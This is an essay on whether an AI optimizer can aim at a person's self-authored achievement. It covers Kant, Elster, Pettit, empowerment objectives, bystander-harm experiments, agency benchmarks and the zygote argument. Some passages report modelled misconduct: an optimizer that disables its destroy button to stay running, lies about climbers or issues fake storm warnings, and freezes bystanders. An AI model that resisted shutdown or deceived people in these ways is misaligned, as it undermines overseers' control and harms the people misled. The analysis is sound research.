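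Teachers also leave more room for failure. *The Solved World*, an essay about life under a benevolent superintelligence, argues that people remain authors of their own lives only if their choices can fail in ways that nobody else will fix. Teachers allow such failure partly because they can't prevent it and partly because it helps them teach. A pupil who fails a practice exam learns what she needs to study. Under the simple objective, a failed climb scores 0 no matter how much Mara learns from it.

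A designer could instead tell the optimizer to leave Mara a 50% chance of failing. *The Solved World* rejects this kind of solution. If a superintelligence decides how much difficulty is good for people and preserves it for them, the essay argues, the areas in which they still make their own choices are "enclosures". Taken at face value, this argument would also condemn teachers, who decide how hard to make an exam. The difference seems to be how much each controls. An examiner doesn't choose a pupil's friends, her other teachers or much of her luck, while a powerful optimizer may have arranged all of Mara's surroundings. The essay concedes that nobody can specify in advance when help becomes this kind of management.

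There are also things a good teacher would refuse to do to make sure her pupil passes, even if nobody could ever find out. Refusing doesn't mean she cares less about the pupil's success. An optimizer that only maximizes the probability of Mara's success has no comparable reason to rule such things out.

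## The view that one person's achievement cannot be another agent's goal

The objection from staged success assumes that an optimizer can have Mara's own achievement as its goal, and concerns how the optimizer would pursue it. A more radical view is that an optimizer can't have this goal. Mara can have the goal of climbing the mountain herself, but nobody else can have the goal that she does so, because nothing anyone else did would count as achieving it. If this is right, rewording the authorship condition won't fix the proposal, because the mistake is to give that condition to an optimizer as something to bring about.

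### Kant on the perfection of others

The best-known argument for this view is a short passage by the philosopher Immanuel Kant. Kant, in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), asks which ends people have a duty to adopt, where an end is something a person acts in order to produce. His answer is one's own perfection and other people's happiness. He says that nobody can swap these around. One's own happiness can't be a duty because everyone wants it anyway, and a duty is a constraint. His argument about other people's perfection goes roughly as follows:

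1. A person's perfection consists in her being able to set her own ends, according to her own notions of duty.
2. Only she can set her ends. Other people can force her to do things that serve their ends, but an end that they forced on her would be "an act of freedom which yet at the same time would not be free".
3. A duty to promote her perfection would therefore require someone else to do what only she can do.
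4. Such a requirement is a contradiction, so nobody else can have this duty.

The argument applies to Mara with "having climbed the mountain herself" in place of "perfection". Her achievement consists in her own climbing, which only she can do, so an optimizer with this goal would be trying to do something that only Mara can do.

Kant's argument fits some parts of authorship better than others. If someone marched Mara up the mountain at gunpoint, she would still make every move with her own muscles. On Kant's account, the gunman can force her to climb but can't make the summit her end. The argument is therefore mainly about whether the climb was Mara's own project, which the condition "Mara has moved or rested under her own power" leaves out.

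The weak point is step 3, which treats promoting something as doing it. Mara's optimizer only has to pick the option that makes her climbing most likely, not do the climbing itself. It may be bad to maximize a score that gives the tailored and shaped setting 0.98, but it isn't contradictory. A runner's sister can likewise want him to win a race, and drive him to the start for that reason, without trying to run it for him.

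A follower of Kant could answer that shaping is different, because an optimizer that spends years making Mara want the summit has set her end for her. Kant says that we explain an event by tracing it to physical causes, and that we couldn't conceive of a will as free if we explained it this way. But Mara's ordinary choices have causes too, so this answer would count against the unrigged climb as much as the rigged one.

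### What Kant allows instead

Kant thinks people have a duty to promote each other's happiness by making other people's morally permitted ends their own. Each person decides what her own happiness includes, but a helper may decline to provide things he doesn't consider part of it, unless she has a right to them.

Mara's end is to climb the mountain herself, and that end is permitted. A helper who adopts her permitted ends would seem to adopt this one, which would make her achievement his goal, contrary to the view.

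One possible reply separates adopting an end from being answerable for the result. Kant makes a similar distinction when he discusses conscience. Keeping a man from deserved remorse is "not indeed my duty but his business", but others have a duty not to tempt him into acts that he will later regret. On this model, a helper might lend Mara a rope and refrain from offering her a helicopter ticket when she is tired, but whether she gets up the mountain would remain her business.

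Kant also leaves the helper some discretion, so even where he lets one person take up another's end, he isn't describing maximization. Duties to adopt an end are "indeterminate", meaning no law fixes how much anyone must do for that end. An optimizer, however, must choose an option that gives Mara a 0.981 chance of success over one that gives her 0.980, even if the extra thousandth requires another year of shaping.

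### States that nobody can produce by aiming at them

The social theorist Jon Elster offers a different reason to think that some goals defeat themselves. His *States that are essentially by-products*, a chapter of *Sour Grapes* (1983), describes mental and social states that can come about only as by-products of actions taken for other ends. Trying to produce such a state prevents it. In his example, a person who tries to be spontaneous fails because they are trying.

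If authorship were a state of this kind, an optimizer that aimed at it would always fail. But some everyday examples show that one person can bring about a state by aiming at it even when another person can't.

| State | Can the person produce it by aiming at it? | Can someone else produce it by aiming at it? |
|---|---|---|
| Being surprised by a party | No, because she would know about the party | Yes, her friends can plan it |
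| Falling asleep | Often not, because effort keeps people awake | Yes, by reading her something dull |
| Freely giving a present | Yes | Not by threatening her |
| Having climbed a mountain herself | Yes | Not by carrying her |

Mara can clearly aim at authorship herself without undermining it, and in this respect authorship is almost the opposite of spontaneity. People climb hard mountains on purpose, and someone who wandered onto the summit by accident in fog would have achieved less.

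Whether other people can bring it about deliberately is less clear. In the last two rows of the table, certain means spoil the result, such as a threat for the present or a winch for the climb. Elster's definition is stricter because it requires any attempt to spoil the result, whatever the means. Someone who wants a friend to get a freely given present can mention that the friend's birthday is on Friday, and the present will be no less free.

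A designer could define authorship so that no other agent can bring it about by aiming at it. Suppose the authorship condition says that nobody except Mara may choose an act because it makes her success more likely. An optimizer that picks the best option for that reason then scores 0. If every option scores 0, it has no reason to prefer any of them, so it might as well pick at random. But a random choice satisfies the condition, so the options that help Mara score higher. This gives the optimizer a reason to pick one of them again, and the objective never settles on an answer. Under this definition the radical view would be literally true, since another agent's help could contribute to Mara's authorship only as a by-product.

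Under the strict clause, almost no mountain climb would count as the climber's own achievement. Climbers usually go up in pairs, and while one climbs, the other handles the rope in the way that helps her, because he wants her to succeed. The clause would disqualify her climb because he wants this. Climbers themselves judge a climb by the kind of help given. In free climbing, the rope may catch a fall but may not take the climber's weight on the way up. A partner may therefore want the climber to succeed, as long as he doesn't haul her up.

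Another agent seems able to want a person to author their own achievement without spoiling that authorship, unless the agent uses certain means to bring it about. Very thorough planning may be one of those means. The philosopher Alfred Mele tests this possibility with a case of a life planned in advance.

### Promoting and honouring

One version of the view does not require any claim about contradiction. On this version, an optimizer could aim at self-authored success, but doing so would be the wrong way to respond to the value of that success.

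Philip Pettit supplied the usual terms for this idea, "promoting" and "honouring" a value. *Consequentialism by Philip Pettit* (2009), Philosophical Disquisitions' summary of his essay, gives the example of a person who thinks that the study of history is the ultimate good. She can promote it by doing whatever leads to the most historical study, or honour it by being a historian. The two often call for the same actions, but they differ if she could bring about more historical study by giving up her own research to raise money for other historians.

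Pettit (2000), in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, sharpens the contrast with two pacifists. One refuses to be violent even if that leads to more violence overall. The other tries to minimize violence overall, even if that means fighting a war to end all wars. The Quakers and the philosopher Bertrand Russell stood on opposite sides of this distinction. Both opposed the First World War, but they disagreed about the Second.

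Suppose that Mara and five other climbers reach a crack that only one person can climb at a time. Mara is first in line and slow. If she climbs at her own pace, the others will probably run out of daylight. The optimizer could winch her up the crack against her will, which would ruin her climb but give the other five more time. The figures below are invented.

| Option | Mara's chance of a self-authored climb | Chance for each of the other five | Expected number of self-authored climbs |
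|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Mara alone | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Winch Mara up | 0 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

An optimizer that promotes self-authored climbs will use the winch, and would do so even for smaller gains. Winching Mara gives up 0.5 expected climbs, so it increases the expected total whenever the others' chances rise above 0.3 each. An agent that honours self-authorship leaves Mara alone and accepts that fewer people will reach the top.

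The original objective counts only Mara's success, so it would protect her from the winch but would not protect the other five. If a fake storm warning would send them home and raise Mara's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.51, the optimizer would issue it. It would give up one expected climb among the five to gain a hundredth of an expected climb for Mara.

What honouring requires of an optimizer isn't obvious. A historian honours history by studying it, but an optimizer can't honour Mara's climb by climbing. Pettit himself came to doubt that every value an agent can promote is also a pattern it can follow in its own life. The nearest pattern the optimizer could follow is something like "never take over or secretly manage another agent's project". As with the rule against carrying Mara, a designer could turn this rule about the optimizer's own conduct into a score that counts only the optimizer's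 own violations.

Even that score would not quite produce honouring. Suppose the optimizer foresees that its operators will order it to winch up two climbers next week unless it winches Mara up today. To minimize its own lifetime total of violations, it would have to use the winch now. Pettit mentions a stricter form of non-consequentialism that avoids this by requiring the agent to follow the pattern at every moment, even if that means following it less well over its whole life.

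### The case for promoting

Pettit favours promoting values over honouring them, mainly because it is simpler, according to Philosophical Disquisitions. People who think that friendship is only to be honoured usually accept that prosperity is to be promoted, so they need two responses to value and a reason for assigning each value to one of them. A consequentialist needs only one response, and that response fits the ordinary idea of rationality as weighing benefits against drawbacks.

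Simplicity is a fair consideration when choosing between moral theories, but it is little consolation to Mara on the winch. She could reply that there is good reason to treat her climb differently from prosperity. Money is worth about the same to her whoever earned it, but the worth of a climb depends on whether she made it herself.

Pettit's later argument is harder to dismiss. Moral judgements should apply to anyone in the same circumstances. If it is right for this optimizer to leave climbers alone, it is right for any similar agent to do so, and whoever judges this has a reason to want all of them to do it. But if one violation would prevent ten by others, that reason seems to favour committing the violation. Pettit concludes that someone who still refuses must treat "right" as relative to the agent, so that the rightness of an act gives only that agent a reason to prefer it. He considers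 this a substantial drawback but doesn't claim that it rules out refusing.

This drawback seems acceptable for Mara's purposes. She wants an optimizer that won't override her, and she doesn't need a theory of rightness that gives every agent the same reasons to want that. Pettit also sets aside the values that make it objectionable to be "a nosy parker", and says that these often count against acting on a preference about how other people behave. Those are the values at stake in the case of the six climbers.

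A promoter might offer to follow a fixed policy of not interfering. Pettit points out that consequentialism allows this, since routines can promote a value better than case-by-case calculation. People have good reason to rely on routines, because they calculate badly and tend to favour themselves. An optimizer that predicts far better than they do has less reason to. If it could identify the exceptional day on which the winch was worth using, using it would serve its objective better than following the policy.

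Pettit's later work suggests why this isn't good enough. Hurley's review of *The Robust Demands of the Good* describes Pettit's attempt to show that a consequentialist can make room for attachment, virtue and respect. On this account, respecting someone requires leaving them alone even if circumstances change. The promoting optimizer fails this test, because it leaves Mara alone if the winch would raise the others' chances to 0.29 but hoists her up the rock if the winch would raise them to 0.31.

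### Supplying conditions

Teachers and parents often help because they want the other person to succeed, which is evidence against the whole view. If Mara's instructor shows her how to place an anchor so that she can climb the mountain herself, her climbing it herself seems to be one of his goals.

A defender can reply that the skill the instructor gives Mara is a condition of her achievement, since she still has to make the climb herself. Political philosophers use a similar distinction for self-respect. In *Worker Control, Self-Respect, and Self-Esteem*, Howard (1984) argues that no society can guarantee everyone self-respect, but that justice requires it to provide conditions that favour it. He thinks worker control of firms would provide such conditions.

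Supplying a condition can itself be controversial. Arneson (1990) defends a right to state-guaranteed jobs for poor people who suffer long unemployment, and has to answer the objection that able-bodied people can't maintain their self-respect unless they earn their keep independently in the market. If that objection is right, the guarantee undermines some of the self-respect the job was supposed to provide. Mara might feel the same way about climbing a mountain if the optimizer had guaranteed her good weather.

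The reply is therefore right that nobody can perform another person's achievement for her. But this doesn't rule out the achievement as another agent's goal, because the instructor uses it to decide which conditions to supply. He teaches Mara to place anchors rather than to juggle because anchors will help her climb.

The view also does little to restrain an optimizer. Tailoring consists entirely of supplying conditions, and an optimizer that does it well enough gets nearly everything it would get by supplying the achievement itself. It would have done all the work before the morning of the climb, so it could even step back then, as a good teacher would.

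Honouring limits the optimizer more firmly, since it forbids secretly managing Mara's climb, however well that would work. But an optimizer that did nothing would honour her perfectly, and Mara might reasonably want some help. A helper needs a goal, and if her success is too dangerous a goal, one candidate is her power to succeed if she chooses to try.

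## The alternative of targeting people's power to succeed

An optimizer that targets Mara's power tries to increase how many goals she could attain and how reliably, and leaves the choice between them to her. Under the simple objective, the optimizer raised its score from 0.30 to 0.98 partly by shaping Mara until she was almost certain to make a full effort. A power objective scores what would happen if she wanted to climb the mountain, so the optimizer gains nothing by making her want to.

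### From channel capacity to agency

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined an agent's "empowerment" as the channel capacity between its actions and later states of its environment. In information theory, channel capacity is the most information, in bits, that a sender can get to a receiver. Here the agent's choice of action is the message, and the later state is what the receiver gets.

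Suppose Mara stands at the start of four paths, each of which reliably leads to a different valley. Her empowerment is log2 4 = 2 bits. If a landslide has diverted all four paths into the same valley, her empowerment is 0 bits, because her choice of path no longer affects where she ends up. It is also 0 if a blizzard will drive her into a random valley whatever she does.

Other researchers then built assistants that try to increase a person's empowerment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes two examples, by Du and colleagues (2020) and Myers and colleagues (2024), which use approximations of empowerment and don't need to model the person's goals. This is attractive because an assistant that has to guess Mara's goal may be wrong, whereas keeping all four paths open helps her whichever valley she wants to reach.

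Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, arrive at a similar target out of concern for safety. A safe AI system is often defined as one that does what people intend. Mitelut et al. object that such a system can also change what people intend, and that giving people simpler, more predictable aims may be easier than solving their original problems. The system would then be shaping people's aims even though its only objective was to satisfy them.

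They propose scoring agency separately from reward. Their formula gives each of a person's available goals a value based on how much it would contribute to her well-being and how able she is to achieve it. It then adds up these values, with a special weight on any goal that an action makes worse. The weight is meant to stop a large gain on one goal from justifying the complete loss of another. As written, though, it multiplies whatever value the goal has left. If an action puts sailing entirely beyond Mara's reach, that value is presumably 0, and it stays 0 whatever the weight. They present the formula as conceptual and call for a new field, "agency foundations", because they think agency is hard to define even when an AI system understands a person's intentions perfectly.

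### Counting the goals a person could attain

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) develop a power objective in much more detail. They object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals and does not account for people's mistakes.

They treat a goal as a set of states of the world in which it counts as attained, such as all the states in which Mara is on the summit. The optimizer forms no beliefs about which goals she actually has. It has a model of what she would do if she had each goal, including the mistakes she would make, and uses it to calculate her goal-attainment capability, C(g), for each goal g:

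- C(g) = 1 if g holds now.
- C(g) = 0 if the process has ended without g.
- Otherwise, C(g) = γ × the expected value of C(g) at the next step.

The discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1, makes reaching a goal later count for less. If Mara would have an 80% chance of reaching the summit in exactly three steps, and no chance of reaching it at any other time, then with γ = 0.99 her capability is 0.8 × 0.99³, or about 0.78.

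Her individual power, I, combines her capabilities for all the goals:

I = log2 of the sum of C(g)² over all goals g.

Most of this formula follows from axioms about how power should behave. The main ones are:

- Neutrality: power depends only on the capabilities, not on which goals they belong to.
- Unreachable goals: adding a goal that the person has no chance of attaining changes nothing.
- Reliability preference: moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
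- Delay invariance: multiplying all capabilities by the same factor doesn't change which of two situations gives more power.
- Composition: if two parts of a person's life don't affect each other, and her goals are combinations of a goal from each, her total power is the sum of her power in each part.

Together with some technical conditions, these imply that the formula must be a logarithm of a sum of capabilities, each raised to some power ζ greater than 1. They don't imply that ζ is 2. Heitzig and Potham argue for that value by symmetry. If Mara can bring about whichever of k outcomes she likes, her power is log2 k for any ζ. If chance picks one of the k outcomes whatever she does, her power is (1 − ζ) log2 k. They suggest that chance is then all-powerful and Mara powerless, so her power should be the exact opposite of the first case, −log2 k, which requires ζ = 2. Someone who doesn't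 think of chance as a rival to Mara has little reason to accept this argument.

### Three goals for Mara

Suppose Mara has three possible goals: being on the summit of the hard mountain, being on a remote island, and having an old motorcycle that works. She hasn't attained any of them yet. The capabilities below are invented.

| What the optimizer does | Capabilities | Sum of squares | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
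| Prepares Mara for the mountain and neglects the rest | 0.99, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.0001 | About 0 bits |
| Helps her with all three | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 1.47 | 0.56 bits |
| Delivers whichever result she asks for | Just under 1 each | Just under 3 | Just under log2 3 = 1.58 bits |

(Counting a goal that she had already attained would add 1 to each sum and leave the order unchanged.)

An optimizer scored only on whether Mara reaches the summit would choose a 0.99 chance of success over a 0.7 chance. Under the power objective, near-certainty of one goal with little chance of any other is worth only about log2 1, or 0 bits, so steering her whole life towards the mountain would score poorly.

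This protection has limits, because squaring favours goals that Mara can reliably achieve. If preparing her for the mountain still left her with capabilities of 0.5 for the other two goals, the squares would sum to about 1.48, and the optimizer would prefer this to 0.7 for each. It would also let her chance at the mountain fall to 0.12 if that raised the other two capabilities to 0.99, which would give her 0.98 bits. Mara would be unhappy with this if the mountain was the only one of the three she cared about. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the optimizer could learn which goals a person is likely to have and weight them accordingly. This would help, but the optimizer would again have to guess what she wants, and the more confident its guess, the closer it would come to having her success as its goal.

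The last row of the table shows a more basic problem. The optimizer scores highest when it is ready to fly Mara to the summit, take her to the island or repair the motorcycle as soon as she asks. Under one of its axioms, C(g) depends only on the probabilities of different courses of events, so it doesn't matter whether Mara climbs to the summit or the optimizer flies her there. C(g) therefore doesn't measure authorship, and it ranks delivery on command above teaching her to climb.

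Under this objective, Mara can climb the mountain herself instead of ordering the helicopter. This is an advantage over an optimizer that flies her up without asking. But people may still stop trying, which is the danger Yudkowsky saw in very reliable help. The objective also gives the optimizer no reason to prefer that Mara use her own abilities rather than only give orders.

Someone could try to fix this by adding "Mara reached the summit under her own power" to the list of goals, with an extra bit in the state to record whether anyone carried her. A helicopter ride would not achieve that goal. But the objective would then contain an authorship condition, and the optimizer would have a reason to increase her chance of meeting it by tailoring the weather and the route. It would still gain nothing by making her want to climb, but it could gain by making her more determined once she did, because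 the model of her behaviour includes how well she pursues each goal. Heitzig and Potham note that if people's rationality varies between situations, the optimizer has an incentive to bring about situations in which they are more rational. That might mean good teaching, or something closer to the years of shaping that made Mara stubborn and unafraid of heights.

### Menus, confirmations and commitments

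Heitzig and Potham work out what an optimizer with this objective would do in several toy models. It is more likely to choose options that score higher, but it doesn't always choose the top one. A parameter controls how strongly it favours higher scores. They prefer this to full maximization partly because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, which a full maximizer might drive to undesirable extremes.

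One model concerns how many options to offer. Suppose Mara has to pick one of k routes, each leading to a different goal, and she is 7.4 times as likely to pick the route she wants as any particular other route. Her capability for each goal is then 7.4 / (7.4 + k − 1). With two routes, her power is 0.63 bits. With six it rises to 1.09 bits, but with 20 it falls back to 0.65 bits, because she picks the wrong route so often. The best number of routes is about 7.4 − 1, or six. An optimizer that maximized channel capacity would offer as many routes as possible, because channel capacity is calculated as if she never picked the wrong one.

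Mistakes also give the optimizer a reason to check the orders it receives. Suppose Mara wants it to fix a rope on the left or right side of a face, but says the wrong side 10% of the time. The optimizer can ask her to confirm, and if her answers don't match, they start again. Each exchange takes one step, with γ = 0.99. Her capability is 0.891 if the optimizer obeys immediately, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two, so it should ask once. More mistakes don't always justify more questions, since she may also fail to confirm a correct order.

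The optimizer would also make binding commitments about its behaviour. If Mara knows that it will lower a rope when she calls and at no other time, she can plan her climb around that. Heitzig and Potham prove that, for one perfectly rational person and a fully maximizing optimizer, committing in advance to what it would have done anyway never reduces the optimizer's score and usually increases it. The proof assumes that the person thinks anything the optimizer hasn't ruled out might happen. A backstop Mara knows about can increase her power more than a secret one, because she can plan around it. This is a large improvement on the simple objective, which gave the optimizer a reason to hide from her that failure was almost impossible.

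Their model of an off switch is less reassuring. The optimizer decides whether to leave a pause button and a destroy button working. In one simulation, the person has 100 bits of power from the rest of her life with the optimizer's help and 90 bits without it. The optimizer disables the destroy button unless the chance that she would use it at any given opportunity is negligible. It leaves the pause button working only if the chance that she would press it is below about 1 in 11. It keeps itself switched on because she would have less power without it. If Mara preferred to have 90 bits and no optimizer, it would probably not let her make that choice permanent.

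### False beliefs and dependence

The optimizer's incentive to be open about its own behaviour doesn't extend to everything it might tell people. Heitzig and Potham warn that it might give people false beliefs about each other when accurate beliefs would make them less able to attain their goals. Suppose several climbers share a limited supply of fuel, and each will take more than her share unless she believes the others would refuse to climb with a cheat. In fact, they would climb with anyone. If the optimizer convinced each climber that the others would refuse, there would be enough fuel for everyone, and all of them would have a better chance of reaching the top.

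In the terms used so far, this is staging, because the climbers act in a false setting. The suggested remedy is to subtract a penalty from the optimizer's score. The penalty grows with the difference between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the optimizer's own model predicts. This would discourage the lie about cheats and encourage the optimizer to share its predictions. But it covers only beliefs about how other people are likely to behave, so a lie about which mountain Mara was on would need a separate penalty. Somebody would also have to decide how large the penalty should be, because the optimizer would still lie if lying raised its score by more than the penalty.

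An optimizer that delivers things on command also makes people dependent on it. To counter this, Heitzig and Potham propose that the optimizer assume some chance of breaking down at each step, or even of becoming an agent that tries to minimize people's power. Abilities that people would keep without the optimizer then become more valuable.

A simplified calculation shows how much this helps. Let d be the chance that the optimizer has broken down by the time Mara needs it. If it has only offered delivery, her capability for each goal is about 1 while it works and 0.1 after it fails, which averages 1 − 0.9d. If it has only taught her, her capability is 0.7 either way. Teaching is better only when d is above one third, which is a pessimistic assumption about a machine meant to be powerful and reliable. Doing both gives 1 − 0.3d, which beats either alone for any d between 0 and 1. Hedging against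 breakdown is therefore a good reason to teach Mara to climb, but not a reason to withdraw the helicopter.

### People who are not being helped

Increasing one person's power can reduce another's. Yang and colleagues studied this in simulated 5-by-5 grids, each containing a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander move towards goals that reappear elsewhere once reached, and boxes and walls get in their way. The assistant learns by trial and error to help the user, and its objective does not include the bystander.

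They had the assistant either maximize the user's empowerment, looking three steps ahead, or infer the user's goal and help her reach it. They also varied what the assistant could do and generated 100 random layouts for each level of ability. They counted the bystander as disempowered if her empowerment was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered: empowerment objective | Bystander disempowered: inferred-goal objective |
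|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

An assistant that could only push boxes sometimes harmed the bystander by occupying her goal for the rest of the episode. Other harm came from neglect, as when a bystander began trapped in a corner and the assistant left her there because the user never needed that square. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when she moved near the user.

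The paper counts any reduction, however small, as disempowerment. An assistant that affected the bystander only by chance might therefore disempower her in around half of the layouts, so the figures near 50% are hard to interpret. To explain the much higher 96%, Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal, and froze her to remove it. The assistant that maximized empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze her. For the most capable assistants, targeting the user's power did far less damage than targeting the user's goal, though it still harmed the bystander in about a quarter of layouts.

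As a remedy, they propose maximizing the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this on 110 layouts in which a person had to collect a key before reaching a goal. The original assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose significantly in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached her goals significantly less often. They add that no way of weighting the two people is obviously correct, and that an assistant may not know what every bystander can do.

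Heitzig and Potham include everyone from the start, and they don't simply add people's powers together. Their formula for a group is

P = −log2 of the sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people,

where a larger ξ gives more protection to the people with the least power. Suppose everyone has 1 bit. If k is at most 2^ξ − 1, then no gain to k other people, however large, can make up for taking one person's last bit. With ξ = 1, this protects Mara's last bit against gains to one other climber. To protect it against gains to five, as in the case of the winch, ξ would have to be at least log2 6, or about 2.6. This is still promoting a value, not honouring it, and a large enough crowd would outweigh her. Heitzig and Potham leave empirical tests of their objective to later work, so nobody yet knows how it would have treated the bystander in the corner.

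### How far language models support people's agency

Existing AI assistants don't maximize anyone's power, but researchers have begun to measure whether these assistants help people act for themselves. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support agency. For each kind, one language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users, and another deducted points from the replies for faults on a fixed list.

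| Behaviour | What happens in the test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | The user leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | The user puts an unusual value ahead of something like money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | The user's message contains one false claim | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | The user asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
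| Encourage learning | The user asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | The user proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

The learning test is closest to Mara's situation. The user, usually a student, wants to work something out and asks the model not to give the answer directly. The typical reply explained the topic in detail and then delivered the answer anyway.

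The benchmark also differs from Heitzig and Potham's measure in how it treats delegated decisions. A model loses points for making a major decision for a user who asks it to, whereas an optimizer that maximized her power would probably check that she meant it and then obey. Sturgeon and colleagues count being the source of one's own actions as part of agency, so their test comes closer to measuring authorship.

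Newer models did better on some measures and worse on others. The newest ones tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81% on clarifying questions, where 12 older models scored below 10%. On social boundaries, Anthropic's models fell from around 90% for the Claude 3.5 generation to between 12% and 24% for Claude 4. People also disagree about what supports agency. When 468 people rated a sample of the replies, the automated judge agreed with their average rating better than individual raters agreed with the average of the others. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to optimize for the scores.

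*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is a broader and more recent test that covers users' sense of agency along with many other aspects of well-being. Across 48,540 simulated conversations, ten leading models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the evaluations that tested for it, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of those that tested for harm. These totals also include matters such as physical safety and privacy, so they are weak evidence about agency in particular.

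Both benchmarks use imaginary users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. They looked for conversations that could lead a person to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really hers, or act in ways that didn't fit her values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

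Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by outcomes rather than capacities. They mainly measure the potential for it, however, because conversations often don't show what a person values or does afterwards. By their definition, a person who lets an assistant write a letter that misstates her views is disempowered, even if she could have written an accurate one herself. A measure of power could miss this case because her options haven't changed. Some users sent personal messages the assistant had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They had received the messages they asked for, but found that they wanted to have written them themselves.

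Users nevertheless gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind. Sharma and colleagues think this may show a weakness in training assistants on people's immediate reactions, but they acknowledge that people may have a robust desire to defer. If so, many people would use an optimizer that delivers on command if they were given one.

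## Whether a success planned by someone else is still one's own

A tailored climb is real in every detail and differs from an ordinary climb only in the optimizer's reasoning behind it. If such a climb is fully Mara's own, the objection from staged success applies only to fakery and hidden help. If it isn't, an optimizer whose goal is for Mara to succeed by herself undermines that goal just by planning her success well.

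Philosophers have mostly approached this question through moral responsibility, asking whether a person deserves praise or blame for an act that someone else planned. Credit for an achievement may follow different rules, but the clearest cases come from the debate about responsibility.

### Diana and Ernie

The best-known case comes from Alfred Mele's book *Free Will and Luck* (2006). A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, so the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future, and she knows enough about both to predict it. She assembles a zygote in a woman called Mary because she has deduced that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will perform an action, A, that brings the event about. Nobody threatens or brainwashes Ernie. He is sane, well informed and very self-controlled, and he does A because he has thought it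 over and judged it best.

Mele's "zygote argument" has two premises:

1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote in a deterministic universe, Ernie is not free and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. Ernie's unusual origin makes no significant difference to his freedom or responsibility, compared with people in a deterministic universe whose zygotes formed in the normal way.

The conclusion is that determinism rules out freedom and responsibility. Compatibilists, who think people could be free and responsible in a deterministic universe, have to reject one of the premises. Mele himself is undecided about the first premise.

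Diana has far more control over Ernie than tailoring would give an optimizer over Mara. She designed him and foresaw everything that would happen to him. So if Ernie's act is still his own, a tailored climb is surely Mara's own. If Ernie's act isn't his own, whether Mara's climb is hers depends on why his act isn't.

### Where the fault might lie

Fischer (2011), in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, thinks Ernie can be fully responsible. He starts with an ordinary couple, John and Mary, whose contraception fails. Their son Ernie grows up and performs an action, A, after careful thought, and the circumstances of his conception seem irrelevant to his responsibility. Fischer then changes the story a little at a time. John and Mary might have wanted a baby, or a baby with particular traits. They might even have had sex at that exact moment because they believed it would lead their son to do A thirty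 years later. Fischer can't see how any of these changes would affect the son's responsibility.

John and Mary are only guessing, however, while Diana knows. A second case addresses this difference. In one version, a robot at a fertility clinic implants a zygote in Mary because a random-number generator produces a 1, and Ernie's life then goes as before. In the other, Diana sneaks into the clinic and implants the same zygote herself, with A in mind. Ernie thinks and does the same things in both versions, so Fischer concludes that he is equally responsible in both.

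Fischer admits that the reasoning also works in reverse. A reader who starts with Diana and feels sure that Ernie isn't responsible can apply that verdict to the robot. He calls the result a stalemate. But both lines of reasoning depend on the claim that the planner's intentions make no difference, which is the claim that matters for Mara. If it is true, a planned success is just as much her own as an unplanned one.

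Kearns's objection in *Aborting the zygote argument* (2011) doesn't require Ernie to be responsible, though Kearns is often grouped with Fischer. He asks what explains Ernie's supposed lack of freedom. If the answer is determinism alone, premise 1 assumes what the argument is meant to prove. If the answer is Diana's manipulation, with or without determinism, then ordinary people differ from Ernie in the respect that matters and premise 2 is false. This defends compatibilism but does little to help Mara, because the second answer attributes the lack of freedom to the planning.

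Several philosophers give the second answer. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, discuss a principle that Robyn Repko Waller proposed in 2014. It holds that a person deserves less praise or blame for an act if three conditions hold:

- another agent effectively intends her to do it;
- that agent brings it about by intervening;
- she did not intentionally bring it about that the agent has this intention.

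A tailored climb meets the first two conditions, but the third depends on how the optimizer got its objective. If Mara told it to get her up the mountain and leave the climbing to her, she gave it the intention herself, and the principle does not reduce her credit. If the optimizer decided on her behalf that she should be a climber, she deserves less credit.

On Marcela Herdova's account, which De Marco and Cyr also discuss, Ernie is Diana's tool. Herdova lists typical marks of being someone's tool. For example, another agent covertly ensures what a person does, has a stake in it, gives her exactly the faculties that suit its own ends, or places her where her reason recommends only one course of action. Tailoring has some of these marks, since the optimizer may act covertly and certainly has a stake in the result. But Mara already had her own reasons to climb, and a clear morning doesn't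 make climbing the only sensible thing to do.

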